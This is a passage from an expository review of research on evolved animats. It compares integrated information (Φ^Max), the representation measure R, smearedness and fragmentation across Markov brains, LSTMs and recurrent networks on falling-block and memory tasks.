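Albantakis and colleagues analysed one lineage from each of their 50 runs per task, taking a sample every 512 generations. They measured Φ^Max and counted the concepts in the whole controller, both inside and outside the main complex. The maximum is 15 concepts, one for each combination of the four internal nodes. They calculated Spearman's correlation between fitness and each measure along every lineage, and averaged the 50 results.

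| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory the task needs | Least | Intermediate | Intermediate | Most |
| Best fitness with one internal node | 92.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Mean fitness at the end | 94.2% | 94.0% | 82.9% | 79.5% |
| Lineages with perfect fitness at the end | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fitness with a Φ^Max of zero | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Correlation of fitness with number of concepts | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
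| Correlation of fitness with Φ^Max | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The correlation between fitness and Φ^Max is stronger in tasks that need more memory, as predicted. The number of concepts correlates with fitness more strongly than Φ^Max does in every task, because it also counts self-loops and nodes outside the main complex, which can help an animat just as much.

The correlations vary widely between lineages. Albantakis and colleagues report that measures of the main complex had a significant positive correlation with fitness in 12 of 50 lineages in Task 1 and in 33 of 50 in Task 4. These counts are probably too high, because neighbouring ancestors are not independent data points. Comparisons between tasks are more reliable because they use separate runs.

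The final Φ^Max was higher in Tasks 2, 3 and 4 than in Task 1, although the animats did much worse on Tasks 3 and 4. A higher Φ^Max in one task than in another therefore does not indicate which animats perform better. To compare tasks at equal fitness, the researchers selected the seven fittest lineages from Task 4, which matched the average fitness in Task 1. These lineages had a significantly higher Φ^Max than the animats in any of the other three tasks. Seven lineages is a small sample, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

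The older measures did not capture the difference in memory requirements between tasks. Whole-system predictive information rose in every task and was higher in Tasks 3 and 4, but mainly because those animats used more internal nodes. It reached similar values in two lineages that solved Task 1 perfectly, one with a main complex and one without. Sensor-to-motor predictive information fell in Tasks 1 and 2 after an early peak. Once the animats had memory, their motors depended less on current sensor input.

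### Perfect play without a main complex

Seven of the 13 lineages that ended with perfect fitness in Task 1 had a Φ^Max of zero. All seven evolved the same wiring, with two internal nodes that each store information in a self-loop. The other six had feedback between nodes and a Φ^Max above zero. In Task 2, six of the 22 perfect lineages had no main complex.

Two of the Task 1 lineages show that integration and fitness can be only loosely linked. In one, fitness stayed at 87.5% until generation 51,200, with a single concept and no main complex. A main complex appeared in the next sample, at generation 51,712, and the sample after that had perfect fitness. The lineage's final average Φ^Max was only 0.10. In the other lineage, integration and fitness rose together at generation 9,216. By generation 13,824 the main complex had disappeared, and fitness jumped at the same time. That lineage also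 later reached perfect fitness.

In Task 4, by contrast, all eight animats with a fitness above 90% had a main complex. The best animat without one reached 89.8%, or 115 of 128 trials, while the best overall solved 125. This is evidence that evolution strongly favours integration when a task needs a lot of memory and nodes are scarce. It does not prove that integration is necessary, and Albantakis and colleagues say that a solution with four internal nodes and no main complex may exist. No animat evolved a perfect solution to Task 4, so the absence of a perfect one without a main complex is weak evidence that none exists.

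The best animat in Task 4 has three internal nodes, A, B and C, and an average Φ^Max of 1.13. When it follows a block to the right, it enters a state in which these nodes specify five concepts: one for each node, one for the pair AC and one for the pair BC. Interacting nodes can thus perform more functions than there are nodes, which helps when only four are available. The concept of the pair AC specifies that all three nodes will be in the same state at the next step. Because that state switches on the right motor, an observer could interpret the concept as "keep going right". Within the theory, though, the concept refers only to the states of A, B and C, not to blocks or directions.

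### More ways to succeed

Animats with a main complex solved the easier tasks in many more ways. Albantakis and colleagues collected every animat with perfect fitness, from all generations of all lineages, and counted their different controllers and behaviours.

| | Transition matrices | Behaviours | Wiring diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, Φ^Max above zero | 341 | 332 | 15 |
| Task 1, Φ^Max of zero | 60 | 44 | 11 |
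| Task 2, Φ^Max above zero | 920 | 407 | 34 |
| Task 2, Φ^Max of zero | 235 | 85 | 30 |

In Task 1, five of the six final animats with a main complex had the same wiring diagram, but all six behaved differently from one another because their nodes computed different functions. The seven without a main complex showed only two types of behaviour.

Once a lineage played perfectly, it rarely switched between having and not having a main complex. Lineages with a main complex kept changing their transition matrices without losing fitness, while the matrices of the other lineages hardly changed. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that populations with integrated controllers should therefore adapt faster when the environment changes, since some members may already be suited to the new conditions. They left testing this to future work.

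The counts in Task 2 partly reflect the number of lineages, because 16 perfect lineages had a main complex at the end and only six did not. Half of the 16 also used three internal nodes instead of two, and a larger network has more possible matrices. The comparison in Task 1 is fairer because it is between six lineages and seven, and the difference there is just as large.

### The same task with fewer sensors or motors

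Because the tasks differ in more than memory, Albantakis and colleagues also changed the animat while keeping the task the same. They evolved 50 more populations on Task 1 with one sensor permanently off. With one sensor, the animat can no longer recognise a block of size 3 from a single reading, so it must work out both size and direction from a sequence of readings.

Mean fitness fell from 94.2% to 82.8%, and the animats evolved more concepts and a higher Φ^Max than those with two sensors. The values were similar to those in Task 4. Four lineages still solved 126 of the 128 trials. Three of them had a main complex, and the fourth reached the same score without one.

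Disabling one motor had a similar effect. Both sensors still worked, but the animat could move in only one direction and had to time its movements over several steps. Mean fitness was 78.8%, and Φ^Max was again higher than in the standard version. The best animat solved 87.5% of trials with an average Φ^Max of 0.38. Whole-system predictive information was about the same with or without these handicaps.

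A third change, adding sensor noise, gave weaker results. Each sensor had a 1% chance of showing the wrong value at each step, which should make memory more useful for catching errors. On average, the animats had no more concepts and no higher integration than those that evolved without noise. The 20 lineages that coped best with noise had more concepts, but the increase in the size of their main complex was not statistically significant.

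These experiments are the best evidence that Φ^Max depends on what a controller has to do. They changed only the animat's access to the world and kept the blocks, the scoring and the number of available internal nodes the same. Φ^Max, although it measures the controller, can therefore rise because the body is worse, even as performance falls.

### Why the correlations are lower than in the maze

The average correlations between Φ^Max and fitness, from 0.11 to 0.50, are much lower than the 0.937 that Edlund and colleagues found for Φ_MC in 2011, but the two calculations differ in several ways.

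The 2011 figure compares the final animats of separate runs, while Albantakis and colleagues compared ancestors within each lineage. Joshi and colleagues' two figures for Φ_MC, 0.79 across runs and 0.69 within lineages, are fairly close, so the difference in method probably explains only part of the gap. It may matter more in Task 1, where mean fitness reached about 82% in the first 5,000 generations, which cover only about ten of the 118 samples in each lineage. Most of the samples come from the long, slow improvement afterwards, when there was little change in fitness for any measure to track.

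The tasks also differ in how much memory they need. Good performance in the maze depends on memory, whereas a single internal node is enough to solve 92.2% of the trials in Task 1 of the falling-block game. Task 4, which needs the most memory, has the highest correlation of the four tasks.

Because of how the two measures are defined, better coordination between sensing and moving can raise Φ_MC by itself, whereas Φ^Max stays at zero until two internal nodes influence each other. A lineage that improves only through self-loops therefore gains fitness while its Φ^Max stays constant.

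Albantakis and colleagues did not report Φ_MC for their animats, so the effects of the new formula and the new task cannot be separated. The correlation of 0.50 in Task 4 uses a different statistic and a different quantity from the 2011 result, so it is not a failed replication.

### Animats in groups

*How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis, 2020) applied Φ^Max to animats that share their world with copies of themselves. The world has two rooms with a gate between them. An animat earns a point for passing through the gate, at most once every 100 steps, and loses 0.075 points whenever it collides with another animat. A trial lasts 500 steps, and the maximum score is 4.

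The standard animat has two forward-facing sensors (one for walls and one for other animats), four internal nodes and two motors. Unlike in the falling-block game, the gates can read the motors, so the motors can serve as extra memory. Fischer and colleagues ran 30 populations for 10,000 generations in each of 15 set-ups, which varied in group size, animat body and collision rules.

Among the animats with the standard body, those that evolved alone or without a penalty for collisions scored highest. They also had a lower Φ^Max than animats in groups of 36, which had to avoid one another. As in the falling-block game, the easier task produced fitter animats with less integration. Most other differences between group sizes were too small to be significant, because Φ^Max varied greatly from run to run. For example, two animats from the same set-up, in which the group size changed at random,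 scored 3.1 and 2.9 but had Φ^Max values of zero and 7.77.

The clearest result came from animats with both types of sensor on three sides. They scored higher than standard animats in groups of the same size and coped better when the researchers changed the group size after evolution. Most of them had a Φ^Max of zero. Fischer and colleagues report the highest value across all the states an animat visits, not the average used in 2014, so zero means the animat had no main complex in any of those states. With more information from the front and sides, the animats apparently had less need to remember and combine what they had sensed earlier.

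Animats that could not sense others, or that had a single sensor for both walls and other animats, scored poorly and had a lower Φ^Max than the standard animats. In the falling-block game, a missing sensor had led to more integration, but many of those animats still learned to play well. A harder task seems to produce more integration only when the animats can evolve to solve it.

### When the body does the work

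Langer and Ay (2021) directly studied the trade-off between body and controller in *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*. Morphological computation is the work that a body saves its controller by the way it interacts with the world. Their example is a bird that senses the earth's magnetic field, so it does not need to work out its direction from the stars as a sailor would.

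Langer and Ay's agent is a simulated two-wheeled robot on a racetrack, and it dies if its body touches a wall. Its two straight sensors register only whether they touch a wall. The controller has two nodes, and the sensors also connect directly to the motors. Langer and Ay varied the length of the sensors from 0.5 to 2.75 units. For each length, they used an optimisation algorithm rather than evolution. It started from 100 random distributions and searched for the behaviour that gave the agent the best chance of surviving its next two moves.

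They measured integration with a quantity called Φ_T, which is also different from Φ^Max. For each controller node, it takes the information that the other node's present state provides about this node's next state, beyond what the node's own present state and the sensors already provide. In the notation used for animats, the term for the first node is

I(B¹_t+1; B²_t | B¹_t, S_t)

Φ_T adds these terms for both nodes over two time steps. Like Φ^Max, it does not count self-loops, but a one-way influence between the nodes is enough to make it positive. The measure of morphological computation was I(S_t+1; S_t | M_t), the information that the present sensor readings give about the next ones when the present action is known.

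As the sensors became longer, Φ_T fell steadily and morphological computation rose. Langer and Ay conclude that the more an agent can rely on its body, the less integrated information its controller requires. However, in one of their control experiments, Φ_T fell in the same way in agents whose controllers had no connection to the motors. These controllers contributed nothing to survival, so a better body cannot have reduced the work they had to do, which makes the conclusion hard to accept as it stands.

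Even in the fully connected agents, Φ_T was highest with the shortest sensors, where the controller had almost no influence on the motors. The controller improved the chance of survival only at sensor lengths between about 1.25 and 2.5, roughly the range in which much information flowed both from the sensors to the controller and from the controller to the motors. Langer and Ay therefore argue that a measure of integration is not enough to explain an agent's behaviour without also considering these two flows.

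The same caution applies to Φ^Max. It depends only on the causes and effects within the main complex, so disconnecting the complex from the motors would not change Φ^Max in any given state.

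## R, a measure of what an agent represents

R is the amount of information that an agent's internal states carry about its environment beyond what its current sensors provide. Marstaller and colleagues designed it partly in response to a dispute in artificial intelligence about whether agents need such information. Φ^Max, by contrast, depends only on a controller's own nodes, so a controller could score highly on it even if its states had nothing to do with the blocks falling towards it.

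### Brooks's case against representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against representation in a 1991 essay, *Intelligence Without Representation*. Most researchers then assumed that an intelligent machine needed a central program that reasoned about an explicit model of the world. Brooks thought nobody understood human-level intelligence well enough to divide it into the right components. He preferred to build simple mobile robots that worked in real surroundings. In his subsumption architecture, several layers of control each connect sensing directly to action. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. The robot does not need an internal map, because it can check its sensors whenever the situation changes.

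According to Marstaller and colleagues, this approach reached the level of insects and then stalled. Each new layer is harder to add than the last, and robots without representations can only solve problems for which present sensor readings are enough. The philosopher Andy Clark calls problems that require past information or knowledge of the context "representation hungry". Marstaller and colleagues agree with Brooks that intelligence should develop through action in a changing world, and that engineers find it hard to design good internal models. They suggest letting evolution produce the models and then measuring them.

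The two sides disagree less than the essay's title implies. Jordanous (2020), a historical study with the same title, quotes a later reply in which Brooks denied having ruled out all representation and accepted partial models of the world. A memory bit that stores a block's direction is a partial model of this kind, so an animat with a positive R would not refute Brooks.

### From a camera to a formula

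Marstaller and colleagues follow the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that a representation stands in for something an agent can no longer sense. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of a person who sees dark clouds, recalls that they often mean rain and decides to wear a raincoat. Such a representation can be wrong, because the clouds may clear.

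A correlation between internal states and the world is therefore not enough. The photo chip of a digital camera matches the scene in front of it point by point, but the camera only stores what comes in through its lens. To exclude cases like this, Marstaller and colleagues ask how much an observer who already knows the sensor states *S* would learn about the environment *E* from the internal states *B*:

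R = I(E;B|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,B)

Writing both terms as joint entropies gives a form that needs only the frequencies of recorded states:

R = H(E,S) + H(B,S) − H(S) − H(E,B,S)

Marstaller and colleagues include the motors in *B* because their networks can use them as memory.

R is never negative and cannot exceed H(B|S), the uncertainty about the internal states that remains once the sensors are known. The camera's internal states depend entirely on its sensors, so H(B|S) is zero and therefore R is too. The same is true of any controller whose internal states depend only on its present input, however complex the processing.

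Marstaller and colleagues also say that the camera lacks a purpose, since what a system represents depends on its goals. The formula for R has no term for goals, so even a video recorder that keeps the previous frame can have a positive R, because the old frame may show a car that has just left the picture. To connect R with purpose, the researchers have to show separately that R rises as agents get better at a task.

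### Three controllers and their values of R

Suppose that *E* is the direction of a falling block, left or right with equal probability, and that *B* is a single bit.

In one controller, *B* is a memory bit that matches the direction 90% of the time, while the sensors carry no information about the direction. Reading *B* reduces the uncertainty about the direction from 1 bit to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so R is about 0.53 bits. The 10% of cases in which the bit is wrong are a simple example of misrepresentation.

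In another controller, *B* copies a sensor that always shows the direction correctly. *B* then carries a full bit of information about the direction, but an observer who knows *S* learns nothing new from *B*, so R is zero.

In a third controller, *B* equals *E* XOR *S*, where *S* is a sensor that switches at random and independently of *E*. The animat standing still under a drifting block had the same structure. *B* alone gives no information about the direction, but *B* and *S* together determine it, so I(E;B) is zero and R is 1 bit.

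The difference between I(E;B) and R is the three-way information I(E;B;S):

R = I(E;B) − I(E;B;S)

| Controller | I(E;B) | I(E;B;S) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Copy of an accurate sensor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E XOR S | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The three-way term is positive when the internal states repeat what the sensors show and negative when the two are more informative together than separately. Hintze and colleagues write in their 2018 comparison of network types that this term is mostly negative. Evolved controllers thus tend to hold information that makes sense mainly in combination with current input, and the XOR controller is an extreme example of this tendency.

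In the 2021 comparison of autonomy measures, Albantakis warns that R "can be difficult to interpret", depending on how the rest of the system processes the sensor information. The XOR controller, for example, has an R of 1 bit, the same as a controller that stores the direction itself, with *B* equal to *E*. A motor could respond to the stored direction by reading *B* alone, but in the XOR controller it must combine *B* with the sensor. If the XOR controller's motor reads *B* one step late, after the sensor has switched at random, the information about the direction is lost unless the old reading was stored.

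Partial information decomposition sorts the information that several sources provide about a target, and it can distinguish the two controllers. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* uses it to split a related measure of autonomy into a unique part, available from the agent's state alone, and a synergistic part, available only from the agent and environment together. R splits in the same way. The whole bit is unique when *B* stores the direction and the sensor is random, and synergistic in the XOR controller.

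### R depends on where the sensors end

R subtracts only what the sensors show now. Suppose one subtracted everything they had ever shown. In a deterministic controller, the internal state follows from the previous internal state and the previous sensor reading:

B_t = f(B_t−1, S_t−1)

One can replace B_t−1 with the same expression one step earlier, and continue back to the start of the trial. If the starting state is always the same, B_t is then a function of the past sensor readings alone. Anyone who knows those readings also knows B_t, so

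I(E_t; B_t | S_0, S_1, …, S_t) = 0

The standing animat, for example, has an R of 1 bit when the observer knows only the present reading, and zero when the observer also knows the reading from two steps earlier.

A positive R in such a controller therefore always comes from past input that the controller has kept, so R measures useful memory. It cannot exceed what an ideal observer could learn about the present environment from the same past input. Albantakis similarly argues that the single bit of autonomy, as measured by A_m, in animats that had to learn cues was probably memory of the environment and might disappear if one conditioned on more past sensor states.

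Random gates complicate this slightly, because an animat that moves left by chance and stores that move in memory has information about its position relative to the block that its sensors may never have provided.

R also leaves out whatever evolution has built into the wiring. A fixed rule is the same in every trial, so it has no entropy and can't share information with anything. In Kirkpatrick's example, the fixed rule is that dark clouds mean rain. While the person looks at the sky, their expectation of rain follows from what they see and adds no information, so R is zero. R becomes positive when the person turns to the wardrobe and still expects rain.

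R depends on which parts of an agent count as sensors. If the animat whose memory bit is right about the block's direction 90% of the time had an extra sensor showing that direction, its R for direction would fall from 0.53 to zero, even if the new sensor were not connected to any gate. Two agents with identical memories can therefore have different values of R if their sensors differ.

### Neural networks and Markov brains on the same task

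Marstaller and colleagues compared Markov brains with artificial neural networks in the falling-block game, which they report is impossible without memory. The animat's sensors leave a gap two units wide in the middle, and only three of the eight sensor patterns that can occur reveal the size of the block.

Both kinds of network had four sensors, ten internal nodes and two motors. The Markov brains used deterministic gates. In the artificial neural networks, each gate added up weighted inputs and compressed the sum to a value between −1 and 1. In an earlier trial with fixed-layer neural networks, R stayed roughly constant while fitness rose, so the researchers let evolution change the wiring of the neural networks too, using nearly the same genetic encoding as for the Markov brains.

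They generated 100,000 random controllers of each kind. The two kinds had similar distributions of fitness and R, so any later difference came from evolution. They then ran 200 populations of each kind for 10,000 generations and calculated R along each line of descent. The 80 trials cover every starting condition, so for a deterministic controller that starts each trial in the same state, the recorded frequencies are complete rather than a sample.

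| | Markov brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with perfect play at the end | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Most trials solved | 80 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Average R over evolution | Rises, to a higher level | Rises |
| Correlation of R with fitness across final animats | 0.55 | −0.10 (not significant) |

Average R rose with average fitness in both kinds of network, and the researchers concluded from this that R increases with fitness whatever the system. The correlations across runs support this conclusion only for Markov brains. Among the neural networks, R did not predict which final animats played better. Even for Markov brains, a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the rankings. Hintze and colleagues' 2017 introduction to Markov brains overstates this relationship when it calls R "highly predictive" of fitness.

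Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks form memories less easily because their gates can only add and compress, whereas a Markov gate can compute any logical function. Another possible explanation is that some neural networks may have held information that the researchers discarded when they rounded each internal value to 0 or 1 to calculate R. They argue that this rounding introduces no bias because the correction terms cancel. But they acknowledge that the cancellation is exact only for very fine divisions, and one bit per node is as coarse as a division can be. Processing a variable cannot add information to it, so rounding can only lower R or leave it unchanged.

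Hintze and colleagues suggest a further reason in their 2018 comparison. A recurrent neural network feeds its earlier states back into itself by design, so it probably carries some information about the environment before selection begins. Fitness can then rise as the network evolves ways to use that information, while R hardly changes.

R was also small in absolute terms. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) puts the values from this experiment at around 0.6 bits and concludes that the animats do not seem to need much information about these categories beyond their sensor inputs. That may understate how much the best animats represented, since 182 of the 200 Markov lineages did not reach perfect play. R is also averaged over whole trials, including the first steps, when an animat may not yet have detected the block.

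### Whether the animats use the information

A high R shows only that information is present. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*, point out that an agent might represent an approaching threat and do nothing about it. Albantakis makes the same objection in *A Tale of Two Animats* and extends it to decoding, in which researchers train a classifier to predict features of the world from recorded internal states. A successful classifier shows that the internal states contain the information, but the network may not use it.

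Marstaller and colleagues found indirect evidence that their Markov brains used their internal states. Sensor-to-motor predictive information rose early and then fell, while the motors' total entropy stayed about the same, so the latest sensor readings explained less and less of what the motors did. Sensor nodes cannot store anything, so the rest of the control must have come from the internal nodes and the motors' own earlier states. The effect was weaker in the neural networks. Atomic synergy rose by almost the same amount in both kinds of network, so that rise is not evidence that Markov brains relied more on memory than the neural networks did.

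This evidence concerns the internal nodes as a whole, so it does not establish that information about size or direction is what moves the animat. Knockouts show which nodes matter for fitness, but a node can carry information about a feature and matter for some other reason.

The researchers also calculated R for individual nodes and individual features. In one Markov brain that played perfectly, six internal nodes were connected. Some mainly carried information about one feature and others about several, and this pattern changed over the generations. The individual values do not add up to the total R, because two nodes can jointly hold information about a feature that neither holds alone. The network's complete logic fits into eight Boolean formulas, one for each connected internal node and each motor, but Marstaller and colleagues still call the design opaque because the formulas do not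 explain its strategy.

### Memory within a single lifetime

Marstaller and colleagues conclude that evolution produces the capacity to represent, and that the representations form while an animat watches a block. To support this, they replaced the present environment with an earlier one and calculated I(E_t−1; B_t | S_t) and I(E_t−2; B_t | S_t). In both kinds of network, the internal states carried more information about the environment one step ago than about the present one. The amount peaked at two steps ago and was lower at three. They attribute this peak to the time an animat needs to compare readings and decide.

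The four features they used to describe the environment make this result harder to interpret.

| Feature | Possible values | Can it change during a trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | No sensor on, or at least one on | Yes |
| Location | Block to the left or right of the animat | Yes |
| Size | Two units or four | No |
| Direction | Block moving left or right | No |

A block keeps its size and direction for the whole trial, so the internal states carry the same information about the present values of these features as about their values two steps earlier, apart from the effect of losing the first step or two of each trial. Almost all of the difference must come from contact and location.

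Contact raises R for past steps because the present sensor readings do not show whether a sensor was on a step ago. A node that copies a sensor with a delay can therefore raise R for the previous step. The readings do show whether a sensor is on now, so contact adds nothing to R for the present. The peak at two steps shows that the networks keep recent sensor input or positions for a while, but it is weak evidence that they gradually work out a block's size and direction. Calculating R for each step of the trial would test whether they do, but Marstaller and colleagues do not report this calculation.

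### Who chooses the features

In this experiment, the world can be in 1,600 states (80 starting conditions times 20 time steps). Marstaller and colleagues did not expect any animat to distinguish all of them, so they reduced the world to the four features in the table. They admit that the selection reflects their bias about what matters and that it certainly underestimates how much one could discover. In 2018, Hintze and colleagues used only size, location and direction, and remarked that there is no obvious way to capture the whole state of the world meaningfully.

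Adding a feature to the description of the environment never lowers R, so any value calculated from a few features is a lower bound on how much information the internal states carry about the world.

A complete description would not solve the problem, however, because R measures relevant information only if someone decides what is relevant. If *E* identified the exact starting condition and time step, it would determine every internal state of a deterministic animat that always starts in the same state. R would then equal H(B|S), the variety of internal states that the sensors don't explain. A node that switched on and off at every step would score about 1 bit, because its state would show whether the block is at an odd or even height. With the four chosen features, the same node would score close to zero.

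Albantakis argues that the basic weakness of all such measures is their reliance on an outside observer, who has to define the categories of external states before their correlation with internal states can be quantified. The result is meaningful to the investigator but may not correspond to anything that matters within the animat.

The best animat in Task 4 has a "keep going right" state that would often coincide with a block moving right, so R for direction could be positive. The recordings alone would not show whether the nodes store the block's direction or only the animat's next action.

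## How information is spread over a network's nodes

R is a single total for a whole network, so a controller that stores 1 bit about a block's size in one node would have the same R as one that spreads that bit over ten. The location can still matter, for example if noise or a mutation disturbs one of the nodes. Hintze and colleagues therefore broke R down by feature and by node in their 2018 comparison of network types.

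### The representation matrix and smearedness

The representation matrix has a row for each feature of the world and a column for each internal node. The entry for feature *f* and node *i* is the information that this one node carries about this one feature, beyond what the sensors show:

R_fi = I(E_f; B_i | S)

In the falling-block game, the features are the block's size, direction and location, and the networks have ten internal nodes, so the matrix has 30 entries. Hintze and colleagues expect that a person designing a controller would give each feature its own node. Most entries would then be zero. In evolved networks, a node often holds information about several features, and a feature often appears in several nodes. Smearedness is a pair of sums that measure these two kinds of overlap.

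Suppose a node holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 bits about size and 0.5 bits about location. The overlap between two features is the smaller of their two values:

| Pair of features | Values | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and size | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Direction and location | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Size and location | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.3 |

The node's total overlap is 0.7 bits. A node with information about only one feature scores zero. Adding up the totals of all nodes gives the overlap within nodes:

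Σ_i Σ_f<g min(R_fi, R_gi)

The overlap across nodes swaps the roles of features and nodes. It takes one feature at a time and compares every pair of nodes:

Σ_f Σ_i<j min(R_fi, R_fj)

Hintze and colleagues call these sums S_N and S_C, but their text reverses the names used in their equations and plots. In the equations, S_N is the overlap within nodes (one node holds several features) and S_C is the overlap across nodes (one feature is spread over several nodes). The mix-up doesn't affect their conclusions, because the three types of network rank in the same order on both sums.

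With three features and ten nodes, the overlap within nodes has 30 terms and the overlap across nodes has 135, so the two sums are not on the same scale. Neither sum corrects for the total amount of information. If every entry in the matrix doubled, both sums would double, so a network that holds more information about the world tends to look more smeared.

### Markov brains, LSTMs and recurrent networks

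Hintze and colleagues evolved Markov brains, recurrent neural networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) on the falling-block game. For each type, they evolved 400 populations of 100 agents for 10,000 generations. LSTMs are recurrent networks with extra parts that control what is kept and what is discarded. In both kinds of neural network, the wiring is fixed and connects nearly everything to everything else, so evolution adjusts only the weights.

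The comparison of smearedness uses only the agents that played perfectly.

| | Markov brains | LSTMs | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with perfect play, out of 400 | 154 | 64 | 130 |
| Smearedness, on both sums | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Tolerance of sensor noise | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

The networks also differ in how their matrices develop. In Markov brains, particular nodes come to encode the information about direction early and continue to do so. Recurrent networks use nearly all of their nodes for it. In LSTMs, the pattern keeps changing between generations, which Hintze and colleagues attribute to the dense wiring. A mutated weight in an LSTM affects the whole network, whereas a mutated gate in a Markov brain affects only the nodes it writes to and those downstream.

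To test robustness, they gave each sensor a chance of showing a random value at each step and raised this chance from zero to 20%. They conclude that sparse representations protect a network from noise. But their trend line runs through only three points, the averages of the three network types. Markov brains also have on-off nodes and sparse wiring, while the neural networks have continuous values and dense wiring, and any of these differences could explain the ranking. A better test would compare networks of the same type that spread information more or less widely over their nodes.

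The networks had also evolved without noise, so the noise in this test was new to them. Kirkpatrick and Hintze studied the effects of noise during evolution in *The role of ambient noise in the evolution of robust mental representations* (2019). In *Controller Noise and the Evolution of Exploration and Exploitation* (2019), Ragusa, Schossau and Hintze added noise to the sensors, hidden states and outputs of evolving agents and found that low to moderate amounts greatly improved their performance on a navigation task.

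Noise also affects networks that learn by gradient descent. The recurrent networks in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) perform best with some noise, usually the amount they had in training. According to *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, training on noisy inputs favors keeping most of a network's neurons off. The 2018 ranking might therefore look different if all three types had evolved with noise.

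### Information that no single node holds

Like the single-node values that Marstaller and colleagues calculated, the entries in the matrix do not capture information that nodes hold only jointly. For example, if a block's direction is the XOR of two internal nodes, each on half the time, and the sensors give no information about the direction, then the two nodes together determine the direction even though neither gives any information about it alone.

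| Node 1 | Node 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | left |
| 0 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 0 | right |
| 1 | 1 | left |

Both entries in the matrix are 0 bits, but the two nodes together carry 1 bit. Smearedness is zero, as it is for a network with one dedicated node per feature, even though neither node here is informative on its own.

This weakens the 2018 result, because a gate in a Markov brain can compute XOR in one step, while a node in a recurrent network cannot. The Markov brains' smearedness might therefore be low partly because the matrix cannot detect some of the information in them. Comparing the matrix with the R of the whole network would help settle this, but Hintze and colleagues do not report that comparison.

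In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) developed a method for finding joint information of this kind. They call it encryption because it works like a one-time pad, a cipher in which the coded message and the key each reveal nothing without the other.

Their method looks for sets of nodes that predict a feature *Y*. A set counts as informative if it provides at least a chosen fraction θ of the feature's entropy:

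I(set; Y) ≥ θ H(Y)

A distinct informative set is a set of nodes that reaches this threshold when none of its smaller subsets does. Fragmentation is the size of the smallest such set. It is 1 if a single node is enough and 2 in the XOR example. If the whole network does not reach the threshold, Bohm and colleagues assign a value of −1.

Unlike R, this calculation does not subtract the information in the sensors, so a node that only copies a sensor can give a feature a fragmentation of 1.

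### Fragmentation matrices in a memory task

A fragmentation matrix has a row for each feature and a column for every possible set of nodes, and each entry is the fraction of the feature's entropy that the set accounts for. Eight memory nodes can form 255 sets, and each additional node roughly doubles that number.

Bohm and colleagues first applied the method to a pure memory task called *n*-back. A Markov brain receives one random bit per step and has five outputs, which must repeat the bits it received one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. Its eight memory nodes are exactly enough, because before each step they must hold all of the last eight bits, each of which is due at some output now or later. The nodes together must encode those bits without loss, but each bit does not need its own node.

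In 250 runs of 40,000 generations, 100 Markov brains reached perfect performance. Bohm and colleagues describe four of them. In the simplest, bits pass along a chain of nodes, and a single node predicts each output. In another, one output depends on a pair of nodes, neither of which predicts it alone. In the most fragmented, one output depends on three nodes.

The brain with the pair shows how encryption works. Node m6 receives a stream of bits *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. Node m2 copies m6, node m7 stores the XOR of m2 and m6, and the output is the XOR of m2 and m7. Each node reads values from the previous step.

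| Step | m6 | m2 | m7 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | | | |
| 2 | b | a | | |
| 3 | c | b | a XOR b | |
| 4 | d | c | b XOR c | (a XOR b) XOR b = a |

The brain encrypts *a* with *b* and decrypts it one step later with the same key. This only delays *a*, which a node that copied m2 could have done more simply. Bohm and colleagues write that this roundabout method is not rare among their evolved brains. Selection rewards correct output, however the brain produces it.

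### Information-flow diagrams

The same method can trace how information moves through a network. The features are now the network's own output and memory nodes after an update, and the predictors are its input and memory nodes before the update. Building a diagram takes four steps:

1. Record every node before and after each update while the network performs its task.
2. For each output and memory node, find all the distinct informative sets that predict its new state perfectly (θ = 1).
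3. Draw an arrow to that node from each member of those sets. Label the arrow with the share of the node's entropy that this one source provides by itself.
4. If several sets predict the same node, discard those that the wiring rules out. Draw the arrows that may still be unnecessary in red.

In the encrypted delay, both arrows into the output are labeled 0, but the two sources together completely determine the output. A method that draws an arrow only where a single node predicts another would miss both connections.

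Bohm and colleagues call the number of arrows in a diagram the information-flow complexity and suggest that it approximates the complexity of the computation. The diagrams depend on recorded behaviour, so the same wiring can produce different diagrams at different times.

Bohm and colleagues' second task was a harder version of the falling-block game, in which an agent must catch all blocks of size 2, avoid all blocks of size 4, and catch blocks of size 3 only if they are moving right. They analysed three Markov brains that played it perfectly, once over whole trials and once over the last quarter of each trial. In all three, the information flow was simpler in the last quarter.

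By that stage, the agent with the simplest brain has already moved into place. A block of size 2 will land between its two pairs of sensors, a block of size 3 moving right will land on one of the inner sensors, and any other block will miss the agent. That inner sensor is on for one block type in six, so it has an entropy of 0.65 bits. The other three sensors never switch on. No arrows lead from the sensors to any other node. A single memory node stores the direction of movement and controls the motors.

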